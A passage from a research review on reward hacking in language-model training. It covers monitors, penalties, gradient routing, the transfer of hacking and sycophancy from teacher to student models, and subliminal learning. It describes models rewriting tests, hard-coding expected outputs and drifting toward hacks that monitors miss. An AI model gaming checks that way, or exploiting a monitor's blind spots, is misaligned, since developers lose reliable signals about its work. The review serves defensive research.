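Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training made reward hacking worse later. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, at three strengths of the KL constraint. They then trained each version further on its own answers to school mathematics problems, scored by an ensemble of three small reward models. They measured the damage by adding up the gap between reward and accuracy, each relative to its starting value, whenever reward was ahead.

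| β in the first stage | Damage in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

This is weak evidence. With only three settings, the damage would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment did not vary early caution alone. A stronger penalty should reduce hacking, so the result is more surprising, but it is still hard to interpret. At the lowest β, the gap was about minus three million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero and that the scale means little.

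Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which makes it more prone to exploiting the reward models. But their own proof implies that variety increases with β, and the measured variety was nearly identical in all three versions.

There is a simpler way in which the result could be true. If training were perfect, two stages would tilt the starting model twice:

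$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\,r_1/\beta_1 \,+\, r_2/\beta_2}$$

Suppose the first stage's comparisons correctly favour a good answer over a hack by 0.5, while the second stage's reward wrongly favours the hack by 0.3. Both answers start out equally likely. With $\beta_2$ = 0.1, the final share of hacks is 80% if $\beta_1$ was 0.31 and 94% if it was 2.38, because the model learned less from the correct comparisons when the first stage was stricter. With $\beta_2$ = 1, the shares for the same two values of $\beta_1$ are 21% and 52%.

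Strictly limiting good training can leave a model more exposed to bad training afterwards, but strictly limiting the bad training still helps in both cases. *Pessimism's Paradox* does not contradict the argument for caution, which concerns the stage when the policy optimises a flawed reward. A proper test would vary the two penalties separately and repeat each run several times.

### Penalise the hack, leave it out or ask for it

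*Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark, compares three interventions used while a model learns to hack an automatic test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the function that checked it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, it found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time.

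Two of the interventions need a monitor. The first, a penalty, subtracts the full reward for a correct answer from the reward of any answer the monitor flags. The second, screening, leaves flagged answers out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained in an environment without the loophole. This result surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

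Screening was less reliable because it removes the reward for a hack without discouraging hacking. The model could still earn full reward for a correct program that also tried to replace the checking function, so these attempts became more common, and some hacking increased with them. A poor monitor also screens out so many honest answers that the few hacks it misses make up a large part of each update.

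The researchers tried several imperfect monitors, with three runs for each combination:

- **A perfect monitor with 10% of its labels flipped.** With penalties, hacking averaged 15%, nearly all of it presumably from the one run that learned the hack.
- **A probe on the model's activations.** It was only about 80% accurate during training, yet with penalties hacking stayed at 0%. With screening, one run learned to hack.
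- **A language model as judge.** Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, though it still caught 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on it gave some protection, but with screening two of the three runs learned to hack.

Unlike the failed probe in Wen and colleagues' study, this one only had to recognise a single distinctive hack.

Penalties reduced programming ability more when the monitor was inaccurate, because they also punished honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening performed about 2.3% better than those trained with penalties. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Most runs had either very little hacking or a great deal, so a developer who tried a method only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

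The third intervention, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor during training. Developers ask for the hack in the training prompt and drop the request afterwards. Because the model hacks on instruction, training should change its behavior less under other instructions. In the benchmark this gave only partial protection: some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole, which requires developers to know about it in advance, and it also reduced performance the most.

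This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that inoculation prompting stops hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour, because the benchmark did not measure that spread. A newer version replaces the prompt with a removable set of parameters that already produces the unwanted behaviour. According to *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, it suppresses unwanted traits more strongly and works on behaviour that is hard to bring out with a prompt. The basic version keeps less of the wanted behaviour than some alternatives.

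### Why a penalty can favour what the monitor misses

If a monitor misses hacks at random, a larger penalty can make up for the misses. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, and the monitor catches 70% of hacks. With a penalty of 1, the average hack still earns 0.3, more than an honest attempt. A penalty of 1.5 lowers that average to −0.05.

Increasing the penalty doesn't prevent a kind of hack that the monitor never flags. For example, a model might solve a hard problem 1% of the time, use a detectable hack 4% of the time, use an undetectable hack 1% of the time, and fail otherwise. Solutions and both kinds of hack earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. The table shows the results of exponential tilting at β = 0.2, with and without a penalty of 1 for detected hacks.

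| | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1% | 15% | 38% |
| Detectable hack | 4% | 60% | 1% |
| Undetectable hack | 1% | 15% | 38% |
| Failure | 94% | 10% | 24% |

The penalty cuts hacking from 75% of answers to 39% and more than doubles the share of correct solutions. But it increases the share of undetectable hacks just as much, because they receive the same reward as correct solutions. The monitor now reports almost no hacking, even though 39% of answers are still hacks. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything.

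Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found this pattern in six small environments with hand-written rewards. In one, a model answering simple questions earned a small extra reward for each of four filler words, but the monitor recognised only three of them. When flagged answers were penalised, the model consistently used the fourth word. Leaving flagged answers out of the update had much the same effect across the six environments.

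The results in *Steering RL Training* show signs of the same thing, although its monitors were not designed to have a blind spot. In runs where hacking took hold despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to establish the cause.

### Learning the hack in parameters that can be removed

Ward and colleagues propose a different use for a fallible monitor, called GRAFT. It leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn from an answer:

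1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of parameters to every layer, the "retain" and "forget" adapters. Both are active when the model writes its answers.
2. An answer that the monitor does not flag updates both adapters.
3. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would receive less training than other answers, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty.
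4. Some extra updates train the model with the forget adapter switched off, so that it learns to work in that state.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

Since a flagged hack still earns its full reward, training does not favour hacks that the monitor misses. But unflagged hacks update the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why deleting the forget adapter should remove them too. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a model that already earns full reward from a detectable hack gains little by finding another. Second, if the forget adapter makes all hacks more likely, an unflagged hack is less surprising and so changes the parameters less. Third, an update from an unflagged hack may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already contains. The first reason fits one of their main experiments, but the evidence for the other two is limited.

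In that experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles with an editable test. The monitor detected one of three kinds of hack. When detected hacks were penalised, the model stopped using that kind and used another in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its answers during training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the 4.7% before training. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so most of the reduction came from directing the updates.

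GRAFT did not always beat simpler methods. Inoculation prompting did equally well in a version of the puzzles where only half the prompts allowed hacking. Models trained with GRAFT also often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. If a model hacks on every problem, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills along with the hack.

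The method also depends on which hacks the monitor catches. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in one of the small environments, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Random misses did less harm, and hacking often fell considerably even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable cases.

A monitor may not need many labelled hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to route training updates using a direction in the model's internals that separates about 20 cheating solutions from clean ones. The signal was not precise enough for this.

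The largest model in Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the six small environments used a model with 135 million. The monitors were simple rules, and the researchers chose environments where they knew penalties would fail. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. It never hacked, even when the prompt told it to, while the same prompt led the model without this training to hack in about 30% of tasks. That test used only one training run per method. Most methods also kept hacking under about 5% when the prompt didn't ask for it.

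None of these experiments used a reward learned from people's preferences. To use GRAFT in RLHF, developers would need a monitor that flags at least some persuasive wrong answers. Deleting the forget adapter would then help with the wrong answers the monitor missed only if the model had learned to give them in much the same way as the flagged ones.

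## Students trained on the outputs of a reward-hacking teacher

Reward hacking in one model may spread to others, because developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones. A teacher trained too much against a learned reward model may become flattering, long-winded and persuasive when wrong, and a student trained on its answers might pick up the same faults. There seems to be no published experiment that overoptimises a teacher in this way, trains a student on its answers and measures the faults in both. The closest evidence on preference-based reward hacking comes from teachers whose faults have no known origin, and the most careful experiments study the hacking of automatic tests.

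### What imitation copies

In the simplest form of distillation, training makes the teacher's answers as probable as possible under the student. Over many answers, this amounts to minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. The formula doesn't distinguish the useful features of an answer from the rest, so if the teacher flatters users in 65% of its answers to some kind of prompt, a perfect student does so in 65% of its own.

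Imitation copies a habit at roughly the teacher's rate, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare habit nearly universal. But developers usually filter the teacher's answers, which can raise the rate. Suppose the teacher flatters 20% of the time, and developers sample four answers to each prompt and keep the one a reward model scores highest. If the reward model always prefers flattery, about 59% of the answers they keep will be flattering. This is best-of-N sampling, but training the student on the selected answers makes the effect permanent.

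A student may also copy the style of an answer without the knowledge behind it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote fluent, confident and well-structured replies that human evaluators rated highly but that were less factual than ChatGPT's. Such a student could be more misleading than its teacher because its confidence is less often justified.

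Real students don't simply converge on their teachers, however. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, trained three models on answers that Llama-2-7B and Mixtral had written to 52,000 ordinary prompts. Answers more than doubled in length both when Llama-2-7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from Llama-2-7B. Copying alone can't explain both results, since each model's original answers would have to be more than twice as long as the other's. Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings of teacher and student. In two of the six, a model learned from its own answers, so at least one model became more toxic without learning from another model.

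Shimabucoro and colleagues mention forgetting as one possible explanation, in which further training of any kind wears away a model's earlier safety training. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with versions distilled from stronger reasoning models and found that the share of harmful requests the models resisted fell from 80% to 20%. A fault that appears after distillation is therefore not necessarily inherited from the teacher. To show that it is, researchers need a second student that learns from a teacher without the fault.

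Whether a student picks up a teacher's habits also depends on the distillation method. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, told a teacher to answer science questions only in Spanish and checked whether students learned to use Spanish along with the science. Most did, except those trained by on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$, which penalises the student for writing text the teacher gives low probability, but hardly at all for omitting text the teacher gives high probability. Because the student wrote in English, the teacher was scoring English text, and it could still predict sensible English continuations. A student might avoid learning a teacher's flattery in the same way, but only if the teacher, given the start of an answer without flattery, assigns reasonable probability to continuing without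 it.

### Sycophantic teachers and preference data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with preference training in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then pushed back with one of 11 replies, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it acknowledge its mistake. The sycophancy rate, which is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12% before DPO and 32% after.

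In about half of the DPO data, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives better answers, but on this test it is also 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained only on those pairs, sycophancy reached 35%. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, it fell to 0.6%.

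DPO's implicit reward explains why the difference between the teachers matters. If one model $C$ writes every preferred answer and another model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

so an answer earns reward for being more typical of $C$ than of $R$. Blank and colleagues approximated this by the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates. Teachers with rates of 20% and 2% give a value of 2.3, while teachers with rates of 60% and 50% give only 0.18, although both of those are far more sycophantic. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, this number accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

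Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. This is consistent with fine-tuning copying the teacher's habits and DPO amplifying the difference between preferred and rejected answers. But the preferred answers were no more likely than the rejected ones to agree with the user, and almost none responded to a user disputing a fact, so the students were not copying visible examples of giving in to users.

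These experiments show that a student can acquire a teacher's sycophancy through preference data, but they don't show what made the teachers sycophantic. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, and overoptimisation against a reward model is only one possible reason.

### Whether to align before or after distilling

A developer who wants a small, well-behaved model can apply preference training to a large model and then distil it, or distil first and then train the small model on preferences. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) compared the two orders using simple Gaussian mixtures and small SmolLM2 language models. Applying preference training before distillation gave higher rewards and more consistent results.

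Their explanation is that distillation tends to drop a model's rarer behaviours, and alignment then struggles to bring them back. Exponential tilting illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose a behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.2, tilting raises the behaviour from 1% of answers to 60%. If distillation has already cut it to 0.01%, the same tilting raises it only to about 1.5%. In the language-model test, though, they aligned a 360-million-parameter model before distillation but a 135-million-parameter model after it, so size may account for part of the difference.

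Cha and Cho used a reward that defined the target exactly, so there was no flaw to exploit. With a flawed reward, a large model would also be more likely than a small one to produce rare answers that fool the reward model. Aligning it before training the student could therefore preserve more of the reward's mistakes as well as more of its benefits. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Aligning the student afterwards may not undo what it inherited either. Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that preference training made students more careful about harm, but left a gap between students of a harm-accepting teacher and students of an ordinary one.

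### A teacher that sometimes edits the test

Researchers can follow a hack from teacher to student much more easily when they can check every answer with automatic tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with the arithmetic puzzles that Ward and colleagues later used to test GRAFT. In each puzzle, the model must use every given number exactly once to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both.

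The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original puzzle under the original rules. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one, for example because the model rewrote the test to always pass or changed the target to a number it could reach. Both rewards are exact and take almost no compute.

The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 solutions with summaries of its reasoning. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers then kept only the solutions that passed the test, as many developers do. Of the 15,599 that remained, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

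A filter that keeps only answers that pass the test can't remove hacks, because hacks pass it too. On hard tasks it also raises their share of the data, because it discards the many failed answers. If a teacher attempts 1,000 problems, solves 100, hacks 20 and fails the rest, hacks make up 2% of all its answers but 17% of those that pass. In Countdown-Code, the filter barely changed the share of hacks because o4-mini's solutions nearly always passed.

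Khalifa and colleagues trained students on the filtered solutions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on eight models without distillation. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The table shows results for five of the other six.

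| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not learn to hack | 96% hacks |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Peaked at 80–90% during training |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time when it always picked its most probable next token, and 85% of the time when it sampled tokens at random in the usual way. In both cases, its ability to solve puzzles honestly had deteriorated as hacking became more common.

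The clearest evidence that the teacher's hacks were responsible comes from a control. The researchers removed all the hacks, fewer than 200 examples, from the training data and repeated the distillation and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. With those examples included, it had hacked almost all of them.

The student also seems to have learned from its teacher which hack to use. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered hacking without a teacher, always changed the target. On the puzzle above, it declared that the target was 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The two models also differ in size, so the teacher may not fully explain the difference.

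Some students hacked more than others, and nobody has explained why. The larger Qwen models hacked more than the smaller models in the table, but the researchers trained every parameter of the smaller models and only a small set of added parameters for models with 7 or 8 billion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B the same way as the larger Qwen models and it still didn't hack, so neither size nor training method is enough to explain the difference.

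### Why so few examples can be enough

Immediately after distillation, the students hacked almost none of the time, as expected from imitating data that was 98.8% honest. Reinforcement learning could then amplify these rare hacks. Suppose a student solves a puzzle 10% of the time, hacks it 1% of the time and otherwise fails. At β = 0.2, tilting raises correct solutions to 86% and hacks to 9%. On a harder puzzle that the student solves only once in 1,000 attempts, hacks rise from 1% to 57%. If the student had initially hacked only once in a million attempts, hacks would remain below 0.1% on both puzzles.

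Hacks probably displaced correct solutions because the same edit to the test works on every puzzle, while each solution works on only one. Training on 4,000 puzzles therefore reinforces that edit thousands of times. Reasoning about the grader has the same advantage over local tricks when training is varied. Tilting does not explain the displacement, because it leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

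Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the share of hacks in the data matters. They kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and replaced honest ones with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. They did this for three models with about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Hacking with 5% hacks | Hacking with 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80%, reached more slowly | About 80% |
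| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |

The researchers conclude that the share of hacks drives the effect. But in a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means a larger number, so this test alone can't separate the two. Comparing it with the main experiment supports their conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, and about 80% of the time after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000. However, the larger dataset also meant more training on honest solutions.

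Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack about 60% of the time without any distillation, and less often after distillation on data with 20% hacks. If a model would discover the hack anyway, even contaminated data may reduce its hacking when it comes from a teacher that usually doesn't hack.

### Hacking on other programming tasks

The students' hacking also spread beyond the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues gave three models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, along with up to three of each problem's tests. They then used GPT-5-nano to find programs that cheated by copying expected results from those tests. One model had to find the largest number that divides a given number evenly. The correct answer in both visible tests was 1, so its program returned 1 for every input, with a comment explaining that this would make the test pass.

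Over distillation and reinforcement learning, the share of cheats among programs that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after distillation and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on harder LeetCode problems, at 10–14%. The models had learned to override a test on the puzzles but copied expected results here, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick.

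The teacher's role in these results is less certain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack the puzzles without a teacher, so its 41% may have little to do with distillation. For Qwen2.5-7B, penalising hacks during reinforcement learning on the puzzles cut cheating on HumanEval to 15%, still five times the original rate. The monitor's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with people's, and telling a cheat from an ordinary bug is partly a matter of judgement.

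### Honest answers that teach hacking

Removing every hack from the teacher's answers worked in Countdown-Code, but it may not always be enough. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest answers to programming problems, and it still hacked more afterward. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack.

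The experiment had four steps:

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the prompt that encouraged hacking. A comparison model trained on its honest answers with the prompt left in place.
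4. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

The comparison model hacked less than before training. The model trained without the prompt hacked more than before, nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on nothing but hacks. In effect, one version of GPT-4o-mini had transferred its focus on passing the tests to another version, using only answers in which it had not hacked.

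The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that came before each program. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to pass the test, then wrote the correct function. A student trained on that passage learns to write a correct function, but also to consider special cases unprompted.

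Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it. Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Every model hacked more when trained without the prompt than with it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there, but it can't be the only cause.

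One commenter suggested that the filter might have created part of the effect. Hacking is less natural on some problems, and on those the model at most talks about a hack without carrying it out. If the filter mostly removed problems where hacking was natural, the remaining data could push the student towards hacking. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could usually find an honest answer even where hacks were common.

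As the reader pointed out, that reply depends on how the researchers chose among the honest answers. Suppose all ten attempts at one problem are honest, but only one of ten is honest at another. If the dataset keeps every honest answer, the first problem appears ten times as often as the second, and the objection still applies. If it keeps one answer per problem, the two count equally. The researchers proposed checking this more directly by selecting answers whose reasoning did not mention the tests. They predicted that halving the mentions would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

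Readers also disagreed about how surprising the result was. Earlier experiments had produced bad behaviour from correctly labelled data, but their test problems differed from their training problems, whereas here both came from the same source. One reader objected that training and testing still differed, because the researchers had filtered hacks out of the training answers but not out of the answers they tested.

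The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Their teacher was also unusual because a prompt had told it to hack. But a teacher that had learned to hack through its own training might reason about tests in much the same way without being told to hack, and a developer who checked only its final programs would miss that reasoning. In later work, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the same team reversed the swap. The model wrote answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour and then trained on them as if the prompt had allowed it, which reduced both special-casing and sycophancy.

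### When the hacking appears

The experiments produced students that behave very differently over time.

| Student | Right after distillation | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on honest answers with the prompt removed | Hacks more than before | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on data with 1.2% hacks | Hacks almost never | Hacks 96% of the time |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | Hacks almost never | Hacks almost never |

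A developer who tested the two Countdown-Code students right after distillation would have trouble telling them apart. Even if Qwen2.5-7B hacked 1% of the time at that stage, more than a third of 100-answer samples would contain no hacks. A short trial run of reinforcement learning would be more informative, since the models that became hackers usually started hacking within about 100 steps. The risk is greatest for people who download a distilled model that appears not to hack and continue training it with their own flawed reward.

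In both experiments the hacks exploited automatic tests, not learned preferences, and Khalifa and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to reward models. One obstacle to extending them is that o4-mini's hacks could be filtered out with arithmetic alone, whereas filtering out a teacher's persuasive wrong answers requires someone who knows the right ones. If a developer filters with the reward model that the teacher learned to exploit, the wrong answers will be among those most likely to pass.

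A few bad examples from a contaminated teacher should matter most for exploits that the student would rarely have found by itself. Most of these students almost never overrode the test before distillation. If a student goes from one hack in a million attempts to one in a hundred, its odds of hacking rise about ten-thousandfold, and reinforcement learning starts from that higher rate. The effect should be smaller for flattery and padding, which are already common in language models. Raising a student's rate of flattery from 20% to 21% increases the odds by only about 6%, which would hardly affect later training.

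## Hidden transfer of traits through harmless-looking data

A careful reader could have found the rewritten tests in the Countdown-Code data, and GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions still contained remarks about passing tests. But a student model can also acquire a trait from data in which nobody can find any sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in their July 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, which gave the effect its name.

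### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a system prompt telling it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded any answer that did not match a strict format, so no words got through.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the prompt.
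4. They asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student preferred owls far more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted copy. The same happened with other animals and with trees. A teacher trained to write insecure code also passed on its misalignment through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It did so again through step-by-step reasoning filtered to keep only correct and harmless examples.

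Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. Later work has looked inside the model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the training updates produced by such data correlate with the direction of the teacher's bias. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block hidden transfer without knowing the trait in advance.

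### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. According to *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, the teacher's learning rate must also be small enough.

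Here is a sketch of why it holds when the student minimises squared error. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given input, let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one step to reduce this difference moves by

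$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is its learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the teacher's outputs on that input have changed at all. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as a penalty for not preferring owls, the student's step reduces that loss too.

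A teacher and a student start as copies of a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both set to zero. The model's owl preference score is $a + b$, and its output on number questions is $a - 0.2b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves both weights to 0.1, which raises its owl score to 0.2 and its number output to 0.08. Training the student only on the teacher's number output brings its own output to 0.08, with $a \approx 0.077$ and $b \approx -0.015$. The student's owl score is then about 0.06, nearly a third of the teacher's, although its training included no owl questions.

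Now suppose the student is a different network, whose number output is $-a + 0.2b$. To match the same 0.08, it has to move the other way, and its liking for owls falls to about −0.06. The sign of the effect depends on chance when the teacher and student don't share weights.

The theorem concerns a single tiny step and does not specify how large the effect is. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Chauhan raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01. The teacher still classified 96.3% of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell from about 50% to 10%, which is chance. The theorem also does not strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt and its weights had not changed.

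### A direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. The team computed one for the teacher by taking its average activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt. They computed another for the student by taking its average activations and subtracting the original model's, with a neutral prompt for both.

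During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, but kept the prompt, almost no transfer occurred. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector, the student acquired the trait from the numbers. Undoing the student's change along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

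This explains how meaningless data can transmit a trait. Adding the cat vector makes the model more likely to name cats, and it also shifts the probabilities of particular numbers in ways that depend on the network. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the vector, which also gives it a liking for cats. The cat vector in another network affects numbers differently, so learning it would not help. Vectors from the open model OLMo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

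The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vectors could not shift the model's stated preference at all, and no preference for any of the four transferred.

Some details of subliminal learning are in dispute. Blank and colleagues obtained it only when they trained a small set of added parameters with optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained it in Pythia-160M, a small open model, while training every parameter with plain gradient descent. Once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference, they also no longer found a detectable link between how well a vector steers a model and transfer.

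They also found that number frequencies alone could carry some of the transfer. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' stated favourite animals without using a teacher, by training the models on uniformly random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between copies of a model trained from different random seeds.

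### How much the starting weights matter

In the original experiments, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano transmitted traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only two different models that transmitted traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition more finely, using models that share only some parts of their pretraining. The table shows the proportion of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students.

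| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The counts in every row are well above chance, so transfer does not require shared weights. But without them the effect is usually small, and most students show none. These models are also tiny by current standards.

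Traits transfer between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) transferred a favourable view of Catholicism, Stalin and other subjects between model families through normal-looking text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to prompts that cover a broad range of subjects. A teacher model answering varied questions has many more chances to make choices that mean the same thing to any reader, including another model.

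### An agent that deletes too readily

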